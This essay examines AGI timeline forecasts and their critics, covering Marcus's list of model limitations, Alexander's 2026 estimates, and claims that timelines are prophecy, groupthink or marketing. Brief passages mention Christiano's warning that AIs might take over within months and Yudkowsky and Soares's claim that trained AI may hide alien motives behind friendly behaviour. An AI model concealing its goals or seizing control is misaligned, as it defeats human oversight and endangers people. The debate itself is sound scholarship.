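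Marcus quoted this with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He thought people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up by giving the companies free publicity and persuading the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He also worried that nobody would listen when true AGI arrived. He sympathised with the aim of preparing for AGI, and wrote that even 10 to 20 years would not be long.

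#### Were they nearly all wrong?

In the passage that Marcus quotes, Mock names no forecast that failed. Yudkowsky's early forecasts did fail, as did a few others covered in this report. But most of the median dates forecast in the 2010s and early 2020s have not yet arrived, and the forecasters who revised them usually did so because AI was improving faster than they had expected. Cotra, for example, greatly underestimated the growth in effective compute.

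Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions for 2025 from a group that mostly expected human-level AI fairly soon. Their median answers were about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Todd, who forecast slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, recalls that many people had accused him of believing company hype.

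The mistaken forecast about public attention does fit another of Mock's complaints, that the communities understand machines better than politics. Mock argued that rationalists imagine officials as sensible people pursuing their own interests, and have no way to account for whims, petty rivalries or bad faith.

But Mock went too far in suggesting that nobody had considered what the American government might do with powerful AI. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power. *AI 2027* may portray officials as calmer than the real ones, but they certainly want control.

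#### What officials believed

It is harder to establish that the forecasts caused the Pentagon's behaviour. Seven months earlier, two White House advisers on AI had publicly rejected them. Mock could answer that Sacks dismissed the danger but still believed AI was important, since he also wrote about helping America win the AI race. That is plausible, but a government can want a technology because its rivals have it or because its staff find it useful, and would probably have wanted AI even if its officials had never read the rationalists' work.

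The claim about the companies' wealth has the same problem. Forecasts of AGI may have attracted investors, and publicity from a company's critics is especially persuasive. But the companies' fast-growing revenue comes from customers, most of whom are presumably paying for what the models can already do. Marcus and Mock describe a real risk of talking about AI as world-changing, but their evidence for cause and effect is mainly the order of events. And a forecast can be accurate even if publishing it has bad effects.

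### Marcus's list of obstacles

Marcus made a more testable argument in a footnote to his essay, where he reprinted a list he had drafted in summer 2025 of things language models still could not do. He concluded that expecting someone to solve all of these problems within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That period ends between summer 2027 and summer 2028, so it is too early to judge his prediction, but several items on the list look very different now.

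| Marcus's objection in summer 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models struggle with reasoning and planning | 94% on the very hard problems of FrontierMath by September 2026 |
| They can't compete with human scientists | An AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but reviewers rejected papers by agents doing open-ended AI research |
| Their coding is at the level of an apprentice | AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, though people still steer or contribute to about 88% of changes |
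| It is hard to find any domain where they act without human help | They complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, about half the time |
| They can't judge how likely their own beliefs are | AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on one forecasting benchmark |
| They hallucinate | Scott Alexander still listed this among their limitations in June 2026 |
| The last stage of getting a technology to work is always slow | No large effect on GDP or employment by autumn 2026 |

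Marcus's remarks about science and coding have held up least well. He had written that he saw no evidence of models outcompeting scientists and technologists except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". Solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations is not menial work. Forecasting also counts against his view, because forecasters score well only by giving sensible probabilities, a skill close to the one he thought models lacked.

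His other objections have held up better. Models still hallucinate, and there is still a gap between an impressive demonstration and a reliable product. He also complained that models rarely update their beliefs in a lasting way, much like Patel's complaint that they don't learn on the job. He wanted "principled solutions", meaning an explanation of why models fail and a method that fixes the cause, and benchmark scores can't show whether anyone has found one.

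Some items were never good tests of AGI. Marcus noted that language models lose at chess to much simpler programs, but so do most people, and a model can run a chess program when it needs one. Losing to a $55 Atari console, as he said they could, is a worse result. He also listed failures to count letters and compare decimals. Mowshowitz had objected in September 2025 that critics tended to find such errors by looking for trick questions, which reveal little about how a model handles ordinary ones.

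The list also sets a higher standard than AGI requires. Marcus asked whether every problem would be "fully solved" and in production within three years, but people misremember things, misjudge their own certainty and make illegal moves at chess. An AI could do most intellectual work at a human level while still having all these faults to some degree. His list does show that AI in 2025 was not AGI, and that anyone forecasting AGI for 2027 was assuming very fast progress on many problems, which has since happened on several of them.

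### Alexander's figures of June 2026

Many of the disputes over these forecasts come from people misattributing predicted dates. In June 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, posted his own estimates in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He said he'd had "a minor spat" with an unnamed person who had misinterpreted his beliefs, and he wanted a single place to send people who asked about them. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and assumed no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

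| Event | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | within 3 years of AGI | within 10 years | no estimate |
| AI is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | within 1 year | within 4 years | within 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | within 2 years | within 10 years | within 50 years |

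Alexander reasoned that AI was already clever enough for most office work, since it could answer questions in quantum physics. He thought it still fell short because it was easily confused, showed little initiative and made things up, and he expected these faults to shrink as time horizons grew. His forecast might be too late if AI sped up its own development, and too early if computing power ran short around 2028 or models needed a way to learn continuously. He gave some probability to dates after 2045, partly because some intelligent people, including Narayanan and Kapoor's camp, seemed to think them possible.

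A reader can quote Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to show that he thinks it is imminent, or his median of 2034 to show that he has backed away from *AI 2027*. Adding the median gap of ten years between AGI and AI doing half of knowledge work puts the latter in about 2044, though medians don't add exactly. Alexander also offered a "modal scenario", with AGI in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s.

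That scenario does not match his probabilities very well. He put 25% on the 18 months or so to the end of 2027, and another 25% on the following seven years combined. 2031 could be more likely than 2027 only if over half of that second 25% fell in that one year. He probably meant the scenario as a typical story, not as a claim about the single most likely year. Even a careful forecaster can easily make this slip, which adds to the confusion between modes and medians that surrounded *AI 2027*.

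In a footnote, Alexander denied having changed his mind since *AI 2027*. He quoted himself saying at the time that there was "only like 20% chance" of things moving as fast as in the scenario, and that his median was in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His denial is nearly right. His later median of 2034 is at the late end of that range or slightly beyond it, but the earlier estimate was for an intelligence explosion and the later one was for AI that can do office jobs. He had never made a firm prediction of 2027, so anyone who accused him of abandoning one was wrong.

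The following table places his median beside others from the period.

| Who | When | Target | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Start of 2025 | Strong AGI | July 2031 |
| Marcus | September 2025 | AGI | about 2036, as Mowshowitz read him |
| EA Forum voters | Late 2025 | Intellectual work of human experts | 2035 |
| Metaculus | About the end of 2025 | Strong AGI | November 2033 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Automation of over 90% of 2025's jobs | 2033 |
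| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Beating professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it arrives this century |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |

These forecasts are for different milestones, so small gaps between them mean little. But Marcus's forecast is much closer to those of the people he calls doomers than to those of the LEAP experts. He disagrees mainly with the minority who expected AGI by 2027 or 2028, and with the companies.

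### Back towards 2027

That minority grew in November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) described many others re-evaluating their dates. Patel, who in 2025 had given even odds that AI would learn office jobs as well as people do by 2032, now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, warned that AIs might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause.

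Krishnan's "proven wrong" looks premature after this, but a change in forecasters' beliefs doesn't prove the forecasts right either. The same forecasters had moved their dates later a year before. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that they were now moving them earlier too quickly. He had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but grew uneasy about what others were concluding from them.

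METR had measured how much AI was speeding up AI research. Tadepalli pointed out that many people with long timelines could accept METR's findings, because they doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that matches the best experts at everything. That step may require data from other fields, which takes time to collect however good the researcher is. He had not thought about this enough to say who was right, but METR's report contained nothing on the question. He also suspected that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments.

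The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly divided the communities' current view into three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Williams, who writes as a sceptic, thought it would be wrong to dismiss these claims as charlatanism, because well-informed people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. Each claim is about both where AI is heading and how fast, so a critic can agree with the communities about the direction and still reject their dates.

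## The comparison with religious prophecy and the charge of marketing

Some critics doubt that AGI timelines are forecasts in the ordinary sense. They see the timelines as religious prophecy in technical language, a belief that a close-knit group sustains by repeating it, or advertising for AI companies. These charges concern where the dates come from, so a critic can make them without saying when AGI will arrive.

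### Paradise after an upheaval

In a 2008 article on "apocalyptic AI", the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular science books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both groups of writers felt trapped in a flawed world and in mortal bodies, and looked forward to a new world where people would have better bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected to get there by moving human minds into machines.

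In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Thelot applies Geraci's comparison to warnings about AI. In these warnings, as in scripture, a terrible upheaval comes before paradise. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

AGI forecasts do resemble religious prophecy, but the resemblance isn't a reason to dismiss them. People told stories about plagues long before anyone could explain them, and governments still have to prepare for epidemics. The comparison would be stronger if forecasters kept their dates whatever happened in AI, or derived them from the story rather than from anything measurable. Moravec at least derived his from computing power, though it turned out to be a poor guide.

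The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known recent version, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), they wanted to know why so many organisations are trying to build AGI. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members and rich backers, and that they descend from 20th-century eugenics, because eugenicists developed transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology. They also see eugenic attitudes in the movements today, including a preoccupation with IQ.

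In their account, the movements also share an eschatology, a doctrine about the final fate of humanity, in which AGI would solve all our problems if it had the right values and bring doom if it didn't. Torres thinks that effective altruists and the "accelerationists" who want AI sooner have "more or less identical" visions of the future, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, Gebru's research institute.

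In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asked whether the label is informative. Defenders of the movements add that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the 1933 Humanist Manifesto, and that there is little sinister about doing so. But Gebru and Torres are right that the groups overlap. Yudkowsky, for example, posted his first forecasts on the Extropians' mailing list.

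The paper has little bearing on timelines, because it explains why people want AGI, not when they will get it. Somebody could accept its whole family tree of ideologies and still have no idea how fast training compute will grow. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a system meant to do everything. That is a serious reason not to build such a system, but it doesn't make one less likely to arrive by 2030.

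Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, compares the AI debate to early Christianity and Marxism. The Apostles taught that nobody could know when Christ would return, but their followers expected to live to see it. Marx claimed only that communism was inevitable, but his followers expected capitalism to end in their lifetimes. Landau-Taylor sees the same split between Yudkowsky and his readers, who name specific years despite his warnings against doing so.

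This fits Yudkowsky after he abandoned his early dates, but it doesn't fit the communities very well. The most precise and most quoted dates came from prominent figures such as Cotra, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo. In the surveys from 2009 to 2016, ordinary LessWrong users put the Singularity more than half a century away. Landau-Taylor grants that such patterns do not directly bear on whether any particular belief is true.

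### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetimes?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. If AI forecasts followed this pattern, that would be good evidence that forecasters were hoping rather than calculating.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested it on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, compiled by researchers at Yudkowsky's institute. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median expert's estimate in a survey. If a prediction covered only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used its date unchanged.

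For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of those predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

But a hopeful forecaster might settle for any date within their own lifetime. Armstrong's earlier write-up, *AI timeline predictions*, includes Sotala's count of such dates. Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and found 31 dates before the predictor's expected death and 34 after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, the split was 19 to 27, so most of these people did not expect to live to see human-level AI.

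Age offers a better test, because a 70-year-old who hopes AI will rescue them needs it sooner than a 30-year-old does. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the same data with duplicates and survey summaries removed, which leaves 65 predictions. The correlation between a person's age and how long they expected to wait for AI was practically zero (−0.017).

The charge that forecasters place AGI within their own lifetimes therefore fails for predictions made up to about 2012, many of them by people outside the two communities. Comparing predicted dates with forecasters' life expectancies would show very little today, because many forecasters now have medians less than ten years away, and nearly all of them expect to live to see AGI, whatever their reasons.

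#### A misread column

One of the paper's main conclusions was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, which suggested that no one was an expert on AI timelines. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition rather than a stated argument. Rodney Brooks, Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert.

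Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public. Armstrong then redid the comparison with four groups.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

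People working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to say it was 10 to 25 years away, though the groups were small. The AGI researchers may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they already believed it would succeed soon.

The lifetime test did not use the misread column. Repeated predictions by the same person could have distorted the test, but Armstrong's earlier write-up counted each person once, and the share of dates within five years of the predictor's death was even lower there, at 6 out of 37.

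### Dates that recede as they approach

The same database gave some support to a different suspicion, that AI is always about 20 years away. Just over a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years away, which is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important but far enough off that nobody will hold the researcher to it. Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the waits they predicted were spread in much the same way. AI Impacts also found that people writing before and after 2000 expected similar waits, although six predictions from before 1980 were unusually optimistic.

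*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an EA Forum post from late 2025, accuses the communities of still doing this. Its author compares them to Elon Musk, who said every year for about seven years that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous, or close to it, within a year or so. The author writes that *AI 2027* had become "AI 2029" and that the Metaculus date had slipped from 2030 to 2033. In a footnote, the author calculates that if the date kept slipping by three years every year, it would be 2057 by 2033, but concedes that this extrapolation is ridiculous.

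The charge that forecasters keep postponing AGI is easy to test by checking whether the wait they predict stays the same length from year to year. If a forecaster keeps the same date, the wait gets one year shorter every year.

| Forecaster | First wait | Later wait | Time between forecasts | Wait shortened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 52 years (2018) | 5 years (January 2026) | About 8 years | 47 years |
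| Cotra | 30 years (2020) | 18 years (2022) | 2 years | 12 years |
| AI researchers | 45 years (2016) | 24 years (2023) | 7 years | 21 years |
| Metaculus users | 6½ years (early 2025) | Just under 8 years (about a year later) | About 1 year | It grew by over a year |

*Waits until each forecaster's median date for AGI or the nearest equivalent.*

The post was right about 2025, but it relied on the only recent year in which the predicted dates moved later. Over longer periods, the predicted time remaining fell by much more than the time that had passed. In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again.

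That doesn't prove the dates right. Yudkowsky extrapolated from the same kind of shrinking wait in 1997 and got 2008. A group's dates can also move closer only because its members have talked themselves into excitement. Ruling that out requires checking whether AI improved faster than the forecasters had expected, and it did on most of the measures scored since 2022.

The post also asked how often millennial beliefs have come true, and suggested "0.00%". It is hard to decide which predictions belong in that category. A commenter on Armstrong's write-up called it "reference class tennis" to group smarter-than-human AI with the Rapture rather than with forecasts about space travel or neuroscience. The count is also biased against predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to count one that came true.

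### A community that shares its sources

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked at how people come to share such views. They describe a hypothetical student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind all these decisions is also shaping how governments and the press think about AI.

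Ahmed and her colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its forecasting, forums, career advice, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

The history of the timelines supports much of this. For example, the Future Fund's estimates were not independent of Open Philanthropy's. However, physicists also train their own students, fund each other's work and share methods. Ahmed and colleagues show how a mistaken date could spread, but they do not show that the dates are mistaken.

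Shared sources do make agreement less informative. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, then n forecasters are worth only this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The February 2026 summit's organisers published answers from 59 people. If the correlation r were 0.5, those people would be equivalent to about two independent forecasters, or about nine at 0.1. Nobody has measured r for this group, but r is probably well above zero because the members read the same reports and talk to each other.

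Some of the pressure toward early dates comes from who chooses to speak. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, as one would expect if people with exciting opinions are keener to publish them. The pattern may be old. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that 63 researchers in an early survey by Donald Michie were apparently more pessimistic than the handful of people who had made public predictions by then.

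People inside the communities worry about this too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers concerned about existential risk left behind academia's problems but perhaps also some of its strengths. Some rationalists complain that many of their peers hold short timelines because everyone around them does, and can repeat the arguments but not discuss them. Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's record out of a similar worry.

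It can be hard to judge how much deferring to experts would change a forecast, even for someone who has thought about it. One user commenting on Ord's *Broad timelines* gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and added that deferring to other experts would not lengthen these estimates by much. Whether that is true depends on which experts the user had in mind, since the LEAP panel, for one, expected AGI decades later.

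The communities encourage some disagreement, for example through Open Philanthropy's 2023 prizes and the competition that produced *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*. Social pressure may also have pushed people towards later AGI dates, as at a confidential 2018 talk on short timelines, if the recollection of it is right.

### Warnings that work as publicity

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's inflated claims and turns them into warnings. The critic sounds hostile but tells the public that the product is extremely powerful. A forecast that AI may end the world within a few years is an obvious candidate, and Marcus's complaint about free publicity is a version of the same idea. But the term applies only if the claims are inflated, so someone who uses it to dismiss a timeline first has to show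 by other means that the timeline is too short.

Torres went further in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), claiming that no group has done more to start the race to build AGI than the people who warn about it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, in 2006 with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010, shortly before they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis went to Thiel's house afterwards to ask for money, and Thiel gave him $1.85 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced of the danger, invested in DeepMind the next year and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

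Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind get funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

Landau-Taylor adds that Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 in return for a board seat for Karnofsky, and that effective altruists let AI companies recruit at their conferences from 2015. He predicts that the same thing will happen with governments, and that officials who come to believe AI is all-powerful will develop it for the military rather than stop it.

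#### Effects and motives

Torres and Landau-Taylor mainly describe effects. Torres writes that the communities started the race "inadvertently", because many members thought somebody would build AGI anyway and that they themselves would do it more safely. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to build the thing they feared. Both said that was entirely plausible, and neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk. If he remembers correctly, they knowingly ran a risk, which is a serious criticism but not a charge of marketing.

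There is good evidence that the communities had a large effect on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders and early funders are on record. The evidence that they had a large effect on AI as a whole is weaker. Transformer points out that the foundations of modern AI came from universities, and that a university laboratory could in theory have made OpenAI's 2018 breakthrough behind GPT with a handful of processors. Somebody else would probably have made it eventually. But a university could not have paid for what followed, so the money plausibly made today's models arrive sooner, though nobody has estimated by how much.

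However large the effect is, it doesn't count against the forecasts, because publicity that attracts money and talent to a field makes early dates more likely to be right.

A charge about motives needs different evidence, such as forecasters who say one thing in public and another in private, or whose dates follow their financial interests. Such interests do exist. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in the company. Readers have good reason to check the arguments of people in that position more carefully.

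Rationalists and effective altruists have not published the dates that a marketer would have chosen. In 2021, when Anthropic's founders were raising their first money, Karnofsky's median forecast was about 2060. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the largest AI data centres, which would not promote the companies that own them. The charge of marketing is stronger against company leaders, who do raise money on the strength of their forecasts. Amodei's failed prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code fits the charge, although a sincere enthusiast could have made the same mistake.

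A forecaster's commercial interest or faith doesn't make a forecast false. Such motives matter most where the forecast depends on judgement that outsiders can't check. Anyone can correct the growth rates in Cotra's spreadsheet without knowing what she hoped for, but Karnofsky's readers had to trust the weights he gave his sources.

Landau-Taylor makes a more sweeping claim about the forecasts themselves, writing that "doomers" rarely give concrete arguments for any timeline and that the arguments they do give are unsound. He is right that stating a view as a probability distribution doesn't justify it. But Cotra's and Davidson's reports and *AI 2027* all lay out their reasoning in enough detail for critics to find specific errors.

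He also makes technological forecasts. He writes that engineering much cleverer human beings within 25 years would be "shockingly, shockingly fast" and that it would more likely take a century or several. That may well be a sensible guess, but it conflicts with his claim that there is no firm ground for predicting any breakthrough.

### Can anything count against them?

People who work on AI and publish timelines themselves have also made the charge of theology. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the argument because they run Mechanize, a start-up whose work, according to its critics, will destroy the world.

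Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training gives AI alien motives, and that its friendly behaviour today is weak evidence to the contrary because companies trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could suspect anybody of hiding bad motives behind friendly behaviour. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without some sign of a plot there is no reason to think so. They call the book's method "more theology than science" because it reasons at length about an all-powerful being that doesn't exist, and because its theory can be made to fit any observation of existing AI.

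One commenter answered that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so the theory predicts that we wouldn't see them yet. That could be true, but it also means its supporters can't point to much evidence for it before it is too late.

This dispute is about what AI will want, not when AGI will arrive, and two people could disagree completely about the first while both expecting AGI in 2032. Erdil has published his own timelines, so he evidently doesn't consider such forecasts theology. The charge of theology comes closest to fitting Yudkowsky's current position on timelines, because he refuses to name a year and hardly anything that happens in the next decade could contradict him.

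A published probability can be tested, but the test can take a long time. Suppose one person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within some period and a sceptic gives it 1%. If AGI arrives in that period, the result favours the first person by 20 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by only about 1.24 to 1 (0.99 to 0.80). The sceptic would need about 14 separate results like this to match the evidence the first person would get from one success.

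This is partly why early timelines can seem impossible to prove wrong, and why forecasts of nearer milestones are useful. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post, collected dated forecasts from company leaders and ordinary users. One user had predicted that within six months a new line of research would produce a small model about as good as GPT-4 that learned continuously. Unlike most prophets, the user welcomed the check, thanking the compiler and pointing out that the deadline hadn't passed yet.

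Bets are another check on sincerity, since people who don't believe their own forecasts should expect to lose money. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. Someone who sincerely expects AGI soon might still refuse, because money won after AGI could be worthless. Caplan avoided this problem in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky in advance.
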